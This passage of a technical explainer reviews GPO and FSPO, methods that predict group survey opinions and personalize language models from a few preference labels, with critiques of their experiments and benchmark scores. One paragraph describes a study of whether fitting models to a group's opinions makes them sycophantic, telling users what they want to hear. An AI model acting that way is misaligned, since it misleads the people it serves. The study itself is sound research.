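The averaging eases the length limit from the previous section, because a question and answer take up one position however long they are. The drought question takes three positions, one for each answer, and fifteen such questions take 45. The small transformer also has less to compute, because the work of comparing positions grows with the square of their number. Since everyone in a survey answers the same questions, a developer can compute each x once, store it and use it for every group.

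As with user embeddings, the predictor can't use any information the vector leaves out. This matters less for survey answers, which are short and differ mainly in content.

### How the predictor learns

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw one of the training groups at random.
2. Draw a number m and split the group's data at random into m context points, which keep their scores, and target points, which don't.
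3. Put a 0 in place of each target's score and let the transformer predict all the missing scores together.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights θ so that the true scores become more probable.

All the options of one question go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, given that 40% chose "a lot" and 40% chose "a little", the predictor could get the last option's share by subtraction.

With n items in the group's dataset, training looks for

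max over θ of E_{g,m} [ Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, y₁, ..., x_m, y_m) ],  i = m+1, ..., n

The sum runs over the targets, and E averages over groups and context sizes. This is the meta-training described in the first section, with groups in place of users. The same x appears with different scores for different groups, and only the context points distinguish one group from another, because the formula includes no group name or description. Zhao and colleagues varied m between 10 and 100 so that the predictor would work with short and long contexts.

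GPO also changes the transformer itself. A language model normally adds position codes to its tokens to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The order of a group's survey answers doesn't matter, so GPO drops the codes, and shuffling the context points leaves every prediction unchanged. Without the codes, the transformer couldn't match each score y to its answer x if they were separate tokens, so GPO joins each pair in one token.

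The other change is the mask, which controls which positions can draw on which. Context points can draw on each other. A target point can draw on the context points but not on other targets, so adding a question about taxes doesn't change the prediction for drought. The objective likewise assumes that the target scores are independent given the context. Zhao and colleagues tried versions that model dependencies between targets and saw no noticeable gain.

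Survey shares for a question must add up to one, so they are not independent. GPO restores this constraint at the end with a softmax, which exponentiates the question's raw scores and divides each exponential by their sum. Raw scores of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.6 for the drought options give exponentials of 3.32, 1.65 and 0.55, and predicted shares of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For a new group, the developer puts its known answers in the context and runs the transformer once, with no further training.

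### Using the predictor to steer a policy

GPO produces scores and no text, so a developer needs some way to turn the scores into responses. Zhao and colleagues describe two.

With best-of-n sampling, the predictor's task depends on the kind of feedback. If people have rated responses, say from 1 to 7, it learns to predict the rating, and the response with the highest predicted rating is selected. If the feedback consists of preference pairs, each context example holds both responses, and the predictor learns which one the group would choose. It then compares every pair among the n candidates and selects the candidate with the highest win rate. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the language model has to write all eight for every response the user sees.

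The alternative is to train the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, using the predicted score as the reward. After training, the system no longer needs the predictor. But a model trained on one group's predicted scores suits only that group, so this method requires separate weights for each group.

The paper tests neither. Its experiments compare the predicted shares with the real ones, so they test prediction and not the writing of responses.

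### The two surveys and the alignment score

Zhao and colleagues took 500 questions from OpinionQA on which American groups often disagree. They used 22 groups, defined by region, education, sex, ideology, income, party, race or religion. Their second dataset was GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built in 2023 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Zhao and colleagues used 2,554 questions and 14 of the 138 countries in it.

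To compare predicted shares P₁ with real shares P₂ over a set of questions Q, they used an alignment score. For OpinionQA it is

A(P₁, P₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [ 1 − WD(P₁(q), P₂(q)) / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of answer options, not counting a refusal. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the share moved times the number of steps it moves. This measure suits OpinionQA because most of the answers have a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all".

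For the drought question, for example, the predictor gave (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the group's real answers were (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Correcting the prediction means moving 0.1 from the first option to the second, one step away, and 0.1 from the first to the third, two steps away. The distance is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. With three options the largest possible distance is 2, so the score is 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85.

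A guess that uses no information, giving each option a third, also scores well. Its distance from this group's answers is only 0.2, for a score of 0.90. Such a guess can score high because real opinions are often spread out, so an alignment score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

Many GlobalOpinionQA questions have options in no particular order, so there the score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. This distance compares both distributions with their midpoint M:

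JD(P₁, P₂) = √( ½ Σ P₁ log(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log(P₂/M) )

The sums run over the answer options. For the drought example, the distance is about 0.15 with natural logarithms, and the score is coincidentally 0.85 again. Scores on the two surveys are not comparable, because the Wasserstein distance counts a shift from "a lot" to "not at all" twice as heavily as a shift from "a lot" to "a little", whereas the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options.

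### GPO against seven baselines

The experiments used two base models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 13B chat. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. They compared it with seven baselines:

| Baseline | How it predicts a group's answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform Distribution | Gives every option the same share |
| LM Base | Takes the base model's own probabilities for the answer options |
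| LM Steered | Does the same after a prompt that describes the group |
| Few-shot Prompt | Adds the group's real answer shares on some other questions to the prompt |
| SFT per group | Fine-tunes the base model separately on each group's example answers |
| Reward Model | Adds a scoring layer to the base model and trains it separately for each group |
| In-Context Finetune | Fine-tunes one model across the training groups to use examples like those in Few-shot Prompt |

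Every method that learns from a group's answers got the same number of example questions, 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2. The base models' context windows limited how many would fit in a prompt.

In-Context Finetune is the method most similar to GPO because it also learns from many groups how to use a few examples, but the language model itself processes the examples, as text. Each training prompt contains a group's answer shares on several questions, followed by a new question. The target answer is sampled from the group's real shares. If 40% of the group said "a lot", that is the target 40% of the time, so training moves the model's probabilities toward the group's distribution. FSPO later meta-trained a language model on users' preference pairs in a similar way.

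On OpinionQA, Alpaca without any steering scored about the same as the uniform guess, and Llama 2 scored lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety training pushes Llama 2 toward the option that looks least harmful. Describing the group in the prompt helped both models, Llama 2 more than Alpaca. Adding the group's real answers to the prompt gave worse results than no steering, perhaps because the models had seen few texts in that format. Fine-tuning separately for each group did better than any of the prompts. It also did better than the separate reward models, which may have overfitted to so few examples.

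GPO's scores were on average 7.1% higher than those of In-Context Finetune, the second-best method, across both base models and all three splits. On GlobalOpinionQA, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. In-Context Finetune again came second with Llama 2 but third with Alpaca. It also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same graphics card.

The 7.1% gain is larger than it sounds because even a uniform guess can score high. With Alpaca, GPO scored between 0.920 and 0.946 on OpinionQA, depending on the split. If the gain was similar for both base models, the runner-up would have scored around 0.87, and GPO would have removed nearly half of the runner-up's error.

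It is less clear how much of this comes from learning about the particular group. All groups answer the same questions, so GPO is trained on other groups' answers to the questions it will be tested on. Those answers alone are enough for a decent guess about a new group. The methods that train separately for each group don't have them, and none of the seven baselines simply predicts the training groups' average answer. The American groups also overlap. A Protestant woman in the South belongs to three of them, so her answers may count toward both a training group and a test group.

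Still, GPO adapts its predictions to each group instead of repeating an average. In a test on Nigeria, its score rose as it received more of the country's answers, and fewer than ten examples were enough to improve it. Few-shot Prompt leveled off, and the two methods with separate training improved slowly. On a question about climate change, GPO's predictions also varied between groups as the real answers did, while Llama 2 with a group description tended to put too much weight on one option. GPO's lead over In-Context Finetune is the most informative comparison, because both methods learned from other groups' answers.

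### Predicting one person's answers

The test most relevant to personalization used individual respondents. Zhao and colleagues took the 15 OpinionQA surveys, each on a different topic, and drew 100 people from each, with 30 answers per person. Each method was given 12 of a person's answers as context and had to predict the other 18. Because a person picks only one option, they measured accuracy, counting the highest-scoring option as the prediction. GPO and In-Context Finetune trained on 40% of the people and were tested on the other 60%. GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 topics, ahead of prompts that listed facts such as a person's age, income and religion. Separate fine-tuning and separate reward models ran on only one topic, guns, because training them for about a thousand people would have taken too much computation. So the experiment offers little evidence on whether separate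 weights predict individuals better or worse. The training and test sets contain different people, which removes the problem of overlapping groups, but those people answered the same questions, so a predictor could do fairly well by learning the most popular answer to each.

### Which parts of the design matter

Zhao and colleagues replaced GPO's transformer with a standard one, which has position codes and predicts the answers one after another. In a separate experiment on OpinionQA, they gave GPO a description of the group along with its answers. The alignment scores with Alpaca were:

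| Version | Trained on 40% of groups | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| Standard transformer | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| GPO on OpinionQA | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| The same with group descriptions | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.926 |

(The paper names both surveys for the first comparison. The scores suggest GlobalOpinionQA, since GPO never fell below 0.92 with Alpaca on the other.)

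The standard transformer also joined each vector to its score, so the loss of 0.02 to 0.04 comes from the position codes, the mask and the sequential prediction. The method of turning text into a vector mattered at least as much. Averaging all the token vectors scored 0.946, using only the last token's vector scored 0.903, and using both scored 0.942.

The group descriptions lowered the score in every split, from 0.946 to 0.926 in the largest. Zhao and colleagues turned each description into a vector with the same language model and attached it to every token. They suspect that GPO, unlike a language model, lacks the world knowledge needed to use a description. The number of groups probably matters too. Training on 80% of 22 groups gives the predictor about 18 descriptions, too few to learn what a new group's description implies. Their explanation fits the finding by Hwang and colleagues,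 in the previous section, that demographics and past opinions together made the best prompts, since a language model already has some idea of what "Protestant, 65, from the Northeast" suggests about a person.

### Later work on the same surveys

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work: all their data were in English, survey samples may not represent a whole group, and multiple-choice answers are far simpler than the long responses people want from an assistant. Fitting a model to a group could also reproduce the group's harmful views or make the model less helpful in other ways, but they did not test for either.

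Another limit is that the base models, Alpaca and Llama 2, date from 2023, so the finding that example answers in the prompt do harm may not hold for newer models. Researchers have kept using such prompts. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) steers models with five of a group's real answer distributions, translated into the language of the test where necessary. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) does the same on both of GPO's surveys, with 26 countries and six American groups. A fair test today would compare GPO with a current model given 15 or 20 example answers in its prompt.

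Another approach trains the language model on far more survey data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on many groups' answers and tests it on OpinionQA, including on groups absent from the training data. The model poorly predicted the opinions of people in the "Other" racial and ethnic category. Any method that relies on a group's name is likely to struggle with this category, because "Other" gives very little information about the people in it. GPO would not need the name because it works from the group's answers.

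*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether fitting a model to a group's opinions also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It fits models to 13 OpinionQA groups, through either the prompt or the weights, and also measures whether the model's opinions move closer to the group's. The training data exclude questions whose most common answer is the same in every group being compared, since those can't help the model tell the groups apart.

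### Groups that keep their own data

GPO's training requires one organization to hold every group's answers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, removed this requirement with federated learning. Each group trains a copy of the GPO predictor on its own data and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round:

θ_{t+1} = Σ_g p_g θ_{g,t}

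Here p_g is group g's share of all the data. On Pew's international survey questions, with Alpaca's vectors and 40% of the groups held out, the averaged predictor scored about 4% higher than one trained centrally. It also converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the training groups.

The speed comparison is misleading as a measure of computation. Each group makes six passes over its own data in every federated round, so 634 rounds is about 3,800 passes per group, roughly three times as many as in the central training. The extra training may also explain some of the higher score. The experiment does show that groups can train a shared predictor without pooling their answers or losing accuracy.

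Srewa and colleagues proposed using the predictor as a reward model, and later work has done so. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a server sends sampled responses to the groups, and each group's predictor returns probabilities that the system converts into rewards. The study compares ways of combining these rewards. *APPA* (2026) also combines group rewards to train a policy with PPO. It gives every group some weight at each step, whereas an earlier method trained only on the group the policy currently served worst.

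These systems use group predictions to find a fairer compromise for one shared policy, so a user from Nigeria and a user from Japan still get the same model. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) is closer to personalization because it adapts both the reward model and the policy from a few examples. It uses neural processes, which predict values at new points from a set of observed ones. GPO's design also comes from this family of models.

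### From surveys to preference pairs

For a chat assistant, the predictor has to handle pairs of responses to whatever a person asks. Zhao and colleagues outlined this version but did not test it, and other researchers have since tried it as a baseline for their own methods. The important comparison is with a shared reward model that ignores who the user is, which a personalized predictor should at least beat.

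In the first such comparison, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPO on real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM and found it 6 to 15 points less accurate than a shared reward model. But the shared model had much more training data. It could learn from the unfiltered dataset of about 23,000 entries, while the personalized methods had only the 23 Chatbot Arena users with enough suitable pairs to train on. The shared model also benefited from fine-tuning the language model itself.

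Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, made the comparison more even. They gave GPO and the shared model the same vectors, taken from a language model that had already been trained as a reward model. The pairwise accuracy was then nearly equal in most cases:

| Test | GPO | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, three model sizes (Ryan and colleagues) | 54–58% | 68–71% |
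| PRISM, three model sizes (Ryan and colleagues) | 55–56% | 62–64% |
| PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 pairs per training user (Cai and colleagues) | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 pairs per training user (Cai and colleagues) | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, new users (Xu and colleagues) | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| PersonalLLM, new simulated users (Xu and colleagues) | 89.6% | 89.0% |
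| HelpSteer2, new simulated users (Xu and colleagues) | 66.4% | 63.2% |

GPO leads by more than a point only on HelpSteer2, where the original reward model scored 67.4% without further training. With vectors from much smaller language models, GPO's accuracy was close to chance for some simulated users in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which a later section covers.

GPO's advantage on surveys has mostly not carried over to preference pairs, likely for at least two reasons. A survey item gives the share of a whole group that chose each option, which is a fairly precise number. A preference pair records a single choice by one person, who might choose differently another time. Fifteen survey questions therefore contain much more usable information than fifteen pairs.

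The other reason is that chat users don't all ask the same questions. On a survey, GPO can learn how people in general answer each question and use the context to adjust for the group. In a chat dataset, Marta asks about wedding cakes and someone else asks about tax law, so GPO has to find what Marta's choices have in common across subjects and apply it to a question that nobody in the training data asked. It has to do this from vectors that a language model computed without regard to Marta's preferences, and they may not capture the differences she cares about.

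## Training the language model to read preference histories

A language model can read Marta's preference pairs as full text instead of as vectors, and training can teach it which differences between two responses tend to matter to people. The same model can also write the personalized response, so the system needs no separate predictor to steer it.

The main example is FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), the meta-training method from the first section. Singh and colleagues trained it on simulated users.

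### One training step

Suppose one of the simulated users is a family-oriented man of 30 from California, an example from the paper. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw a user from the training set, here the Californian.
2. Draw a few of his labeled pairs and put them in the prompt. In one, he chose taking his children to a museum at the weekend over a bar crawl.
3. Draw another of his pairs and add only its question, which asks for a five-day trip to Mexico. He chose a family holiday on the Riviera Maya over the nightlife of Cancún.
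4. Compute how probable the policy makes each of the two Mexico responses, given that prompt.
5. Adjust the shared weights so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Another simulated user, who likes bars, would choose Cancún, so the policy can match both users' preferences only by reading their earlier choices. Each time training returns to the Californian, it draws a new set of his pairs, so the policy can't memorize a fixed set of examples for him. The basic method needs only an ID that links the pairs he labeled, not a description of him.

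Step 5 can use either of two losses. Both depend on how far training has widened the gap between the two responses:

h = log [π_θ(y⁺ | x, C) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, C)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x, C) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, C)]

C stands for the context pairs. The DPO loss from the first section is −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows, so training always has a reason to widen the gap further. IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a target instead:

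L = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. With β = 0.005, the value Singh and colleagues recommend, the target is 100, which is a fraction of a point per token over responses of a few hundred tokens.

Before this stage, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write the chosen responses, with the same kind of examples in the prompt. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model with three billion parameters.

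### How much a few labels can convey

Singh and colleagues treat N labels as N bits of information about the user. Each label on a given pair has two possible values, so four labels allow 16 patterns and eight allow 256. Their largest test, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated users, so telling them all apart would take at least 11 labels. But the policy only needs enough information to answer the next question well, which doesn't require identifying the user.

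In practice, N labels carry less than N bits. If three quarters of users choose the same response, the label carries about 0.8 bits on average, and if everybody agrees, it carries none. Labels for two pairs on the same topic, such as bar crawls, also partly repeat each other. Singh and colleagues accepted this limit because they thought using labels could help a policy trained on simulated users work for real ones. Labels have the same form whether they come from simulated or real people, while the chat histories of the two may read quite differently.

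A single label also leaves out how strong the preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, examined what follows from this in a very simplified transformer with one layer. They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of response features, with weights θ. Let d be the difference between the features of two responses, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on the choice. Their transformer averages z·d over the examples and multiplies the result by a matrix that training has fixed. With unlimited examples the average settles at

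μ(θ) = E[ tanh(½ d·θ) d ]

The tanh function flattens out for large values, so doubling θ does not double μ. No single matrix can therefore turn μ back into θ for every user, and the predictions stay biased for some users no matter how many examples the transformer reads.

The proof shows a limit of the simplified transformer, not the fundamental limit of binary labels that Sun and colleagues claim. Under Bradley–Terry, people choose less consistently when they care less, so a long enough record reveals the strength of their preferences, and ordinary logistic regression could recover θ from it. With only eight labels, however, any model would have little repetition from which to infer strength.

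### Inferring a description first

Singh and colleagues also tested a version with an extra step, called user description rationalization (RAT). The policy first writes a description of the user from the labeled pairs, then answers the question given both the pairs and the description. A system can store the description and reuse it for later questions.

RAT trains the first step by having the model write several descriptions of a simulated user. The description closer in meaning to the true one is the chosen response, and the preference loss trains the model to favor it. Unlike PLUS, the trained summarizer described earlier, RAT rewards descriptions for resembling a true one, so it must be trained on users whose true descriptions are known, such as simulated users. After training, it needs only a real user's labeled pairs.

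In a sample from the paper, the true user is a 53-year-old woman in North America who writes a travel blog, loves spontaneous adventures and cares about long-term financial security. From her choices, the model inferred someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth above technology and material wealth. It missed her age and her blog. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens, conservation work and animal shelters. Singh and colleagues consider the description a match, and it does fit some of the true persona, such as her interest in mindfulness. But none of the volunteering suggestions involved travel, which a travel blogger might have wanted.

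### Making simulated users varied and consistent

Singh and colleagues thought no open dataset had enough labeled pairs from enough real people, so they generated more than a million pairs with language models. Because of the training step, the simulated users had to meet two requirements.

Training teaches the policy to use a user's history only if users differ from one another and each user's choices are consistent. If everyone preferred the museum, the policy could learn that answer without using the examples. Consistency matters because the Californian's earlier pairs would not help predict his next choice if they contradicted one another.

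For Roleplay, Singh and colleagues wrote 30 personas for each combination of age, region and gender. GPT-4o generated general questions and questions that only people with a certain trait would ask, such as an older person's question about retirement. The responses were harder to vary. Ten answers by Llama 3.2 3B to the same question had an average similarity of 0.96. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, lowered that only to 0.94.

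The answers varied more when a model first listed different viewpoints on the question and then wrote one answer from each. For learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. This lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several different models lowered it to 0.71.

The first personas were too vague to produce consistent preferences. A persona that doesn't mention food gives GPT-4o no basis for choosing between two dinners, so the same user might prefer vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o go through a set of pairs for each persona. When the description didn't favor either response, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a line to the description to justify the pick. It then labeled all the pairs again using the finished description. The random picks also give personas some tastes that don't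 follow from their age or region, which should reduce stereotyping.

To measure the effect, they sampled GPT-4o's label ten times for the same persona and pair. The average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is, fell from 0.64 nats (a split of about 66 to 34) to 0.13 nats (about 97 to 3). An even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

They also had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the order changed the verdict. They regenerated data if users disagreed too much, since a policy can apply what it learns from one user to another only if their preferences have something in common.

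The similarity and entropy figures show that the data became more varied and more consistent. The paper doesn't show how much this helped the policy, because its ablations change the amount of data and the number of examples but not the variety or consistency of the users. Real people are also unlikely to repeat their choices 97% of the time.

### Results on simulated users

In the Roleplay test, each method answered new questions from simulated users who were not in the training data. GPT-4o read the true description of the user and chose between the method's response and one from the untrained base model, which was given no information about the user.

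| Method | Information about the user | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Labeled pairs | 63.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | Labeled pairs | 62.8% |
| VPL, a method that learns a vector for each user | Labeled pairs | 67.3% |
| IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | Labeled pairs | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | Labeled pairs | 82.6% |
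| FSPO with RAT | Labeled pairs and an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Base model with the true description | True description | 90.9% |

The paper labels the second row "GPO", but that row is the language model itself, fine-tuned to write chosen responses with a user's pairs in the prompt. It doesn't use the small separate transformer from the previous section. The closest method in the GPO experiments is the baseline called In-Context Finetune, so the 20-point gap between this row and FSPO doesn't show that FSPO beats GPO. The table also doesn't include a model fine-tuned separately for each user, so it offers no evidence on whether per-user weights would do better.

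IPO without any user information beats the base model 72.4% of the time by writing responses that GPT-4o prefers for simulated users in general. About 22 of the 33 points by which FSPO exceeds 50% therefore require no personalization, and reading the user's choices adds roughly ten more. Few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning scored lower than this version of IPO, even though both had the user's choices.

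FSPO needs several examples before it gains anything from them:

| Examples in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

With four examples, FSPO only matches IPO without user information, and almost all of its advantage appears between four and eight examples. The amount of training data has a similar effect. FSPO scored 70.1% with a tenth of each user's preference data, 69.5% with a quarter, 78.3% with half and 82.6% with all of it. Singh and colleagues did not test more than eight examples, so it is unclear where the gains level off.

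RAT scores 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.9% for the base model with the true description. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that RAT effectively recovers the description, and they treat 90.9% as an upper bound. But that base model had no preference training, which alone was enough to score 72.4%. A model with both the training and the true description might do better than either. RAT could reach 90.3% with a partly wrong description, as in the travel writer's case, because it also benefits from the training.

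Another weakness of all these scores is that GPT-4o both labeled the training pairs and judged the final responses, using the same kind of persona for each. FSPO may therefore have learned what GPT-4o expects a 53-year-old travel writer to like.

FSPO also came first among the methods that didn't infer a description on the two other tasks. One task is to write explanations suited to the user's level of education. With 550 users whose expertise varied by field, FSPO won 91.8% of comparisons, against 81.4% for few-shot prompting. The other task is to write film and book reviews for users who want them positive or negative, short or long. FSPO with eight examples scored 80.4% on this task, and RAT raised that to 92.3%.

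### Tests with real people

Singh and colleagues also ran a human study, which avoids having GPT-4o judge its own idea of a person. They recruited 50 people, split evenly across genders and continents, through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. Then, for each of 11 new questions, they chose between an FSPO response fitted to their earlier choices and a baseline response. Because everyone labeled the same pairs, only a limited number of patterns of choices were possible, so the researchers could generate the FSPO responses for all of them in advance.

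FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the same dataset. The researchers asked the base model for paragraphs about as long as FSPO's and made sure that both responses offered the same number of suggestions. A one-sided binomial test against 50% gave a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. That test normally assumes that judgments are independent, and each person made several, but a preference this clear would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

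People preferred FSPO's responses, but it is less clear that they did so because the responses were personalized. With simulated users, IPO without user information beat the same base model 72.4% of the time, and the human study did not include that method. The fine-tuned baseline helps a little because it learned from the same responses, but it never learned from rejected ones. Showing participants FSPO responses based on someone else's choices would have settled the question.

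The paper's appendix reports a second test on real people's data, which measures only prediction. On PRISM, FSPO ranked 82.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61.7% for IPO without user information. IPO's result is in line with other work, but FSPO's is far higher. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a shared reward model reached 63% on PRISM, and GPO and VPL reached between 57% and 60%. No method exceeded 65% in the previous section's comparisons either.

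The test sets differ, and FSPO fine-tunes the whole language model, but an advantage of about 20 points still needs an explanation. The appendix doesn't describe how Singh and colleagues divided each participant's ratings between the prompt and the test. PRISM participants often rated several answers to the same question. If pairs from one question appeared in both the prompt and the test, the prompt could reveal that a response in the test pair had won or lost another comparison. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but the 82.8% result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with prompt and test pairs from separate conversations.

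### A much lower score on the same data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on Singh and colleagues' datasets and again used GPT-4o as the judge. One of their baselines is close to FSPO with the DPO loss: it puts the raw pairs in the prompt and trains the shared policy to read them. The win rates against the base model were:

| Method | Tokens about the user | Reviews | Explanations | Roleplay |
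|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs, no training | about 3,000 | 53.5% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Raw pairs, DPO training | about 3,000 | 89.5% | 56.1% | 38.7% |
| LoRE, a learned vector for each user | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% | 65.3% |
| POPI, a learned summary and DPO training | 53 to 320 | 88.1% | 64.0% | 70.1% |

On Roleplay, the trained policy lost to the base model, whereas FSPO had won more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and Singh and colleagues on about 360,000, which fits the finding that FSPO needs a lot of data. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because prompting the untrained model with raw pairs, which uses no training data, scored 63.2% in one paper and 35.3% in the other. The prompts or judging conditions must also have differed, so FSPO's results may depend heavily on details of the set-up.

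The trained policy also ranked 65.3% of the held-out Roleplay pairs correctly, but the responses it wrote won only 38.7% of their comparisons. Here too, better prediction did not lead to better responses.

POPI replaces the raw preference pairs with a short summary. Reinforcement learning first trains a summarizer to write text that lowers the DPO loss of the policy that receives it, and a second stage trains the policy on the summaries. This worked well for explanations, where a useful summary can be as simple as "wants technical terms". For Roleplay, Chen and colleagues found that the summaries contained little beyond the user's general interests. Some of POPI's 70.1% may therefore come from better responses overall rather than personalization, and the paper doesn't test this against a baseline trained without user information.

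Larger models did not reliably make good use of raw preference pairs. With the pairs in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 beat its own unpersonalized responses 72% of the time on explanations but only 14% on Roleplay. Chen and colleagues suspect that eight pairs on scattered topics distract a model more than they help it. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Adapting during a conversation

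FSPO cannot personalize anything until the user has labeled pairs. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting the labels during use. Its Preference Pretrained Transformer offers two responses to each question, and the user picks one. The system then adds the question, both responses and the choice to the prompt for the next question.

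The training resembles FSPO training with the DPO loss, except that each history comes from a group of users with the same tastes and the reference policy isn't given the history.

Ideally, such a system would sometimes offer a pair of responses because the user's choice would reveal a lot about them. Lau and colleagues' full objective allows for this, since the quality of later answers depends on which pairs the policy offered earlier. They could not optimize it exactly, so they trained on histories with responses from a fixed reference policy instead. The trained policy learns to use whatever choices are in the history, but training does not reward it for offering informative pairs.

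The experiment uses lists of three numbers as "questions" and has four possible "responses", with no actual language. Each of three groups of users ranks the responses differently. A small six-layer transformer had 15 turns to infer a user's preferences. Its rewards rose over the turns, both for users from each group and for a user with mixed tastes. It also beat Personalized Soups, a method that trains one model per group and blends their weights to suit the user.

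There are only three groups of users, so a few choices are enough to learn nearly everything about a user. The test questions also came from the training set. Lau and colleagues name the lack of experiments with large language models as the key limitation. The results show that the loop works in principle, but not how many turns Marta would need or whether she would put up with comparing two answers every time.

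### How varied the training users need to be

A policy that learns from simulated users depends on their covering the ways in which real users differ. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, worked out a condition for this in a simpler model. Each user i has a vector of weights λᵢ, and the reward for a response is

r(x, y, i) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ lists features of the response that the system has to learn from people's choices. Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and three users with weights (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0). All three care only about brevity, so their choices can't reveal whether the system measures warmth correctly. A million more users like them would not help, but one user with weights (0, 1) would.

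A simple learner's total regret (the reward lost by not choosing each user's best response) stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, provided that the average of λᵢλᵢᵀ over users has full rank. Full rank means that every direction in feature space matters to at least one user. The exact condition is weaker and requires this only of directions that can change which response is best. If this weaker condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

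In Kang's simulation with ten users and ten features, the losses stopped growing early in a run of 400,000 rounds. The theorem assumes a separate vector for each user and covers people already in the system, so it does not directly apply to a language model that reads a new user's choices in its prompt. For FSPO, it mainly suggests checking which kinds of taste the personas cover before adding more personas.

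There is some experimental evidence that training on more varied users helps. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) trains a network that turns a user's profile into an adapter. Drawing the training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 improved results in every task category, while adding more users brought no significant gain. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper that isn't about users, finds that varied tasks also speed up training. The model first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns their differences. With enough variety, it can handle kinds of tasks that had zero probability in training.

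How well this works for people probably depends on how much they differ from the users in training. FSPO's review task includes users who combine two traits from training in a new way, such as wanting reviews that are both short and negative. With eight examples, FSPO won 73.6% of comparisons for these users, compared with 80.4% for the kinds of user it had trained on. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning with the same examples shrank from 15 points to three.

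Sun and colleagues tested a larger change by simulating users whose weights came from a different distribution than the training users'. For these users, the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters fell from 92.5% to 69.4%. When the model also received the time each choice took, its accuracy was 90.5% for familiar users and 87.5% for unfamiliar ones. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times provide some of the information about strength that labels lack.

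The effect was smaller in real data from 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 examples, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for people who were not in the training data. Response times would be harder for a chat service to use, because someone who takes a minute to choose between two long answers may just be reading them.

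## Training separate weights for each user

GPO and FSPO train once on many people and then only read a new user's choices. A developer who wants per-user weights has to run some training for each person:

1. Choose a starting model, which can be an ordinary chat model or one already trained on other users' data.
2. Attach a new adapter and freeze all the other weights. One of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.
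3. Train the adapter on the person's data, with supervised fine-tuning if the history consists of texts and with DPO if it consists of preference pairs.
4. Stop early, often after two or three passes over the data.
5. Save the adapter and load it whenever that person writes.

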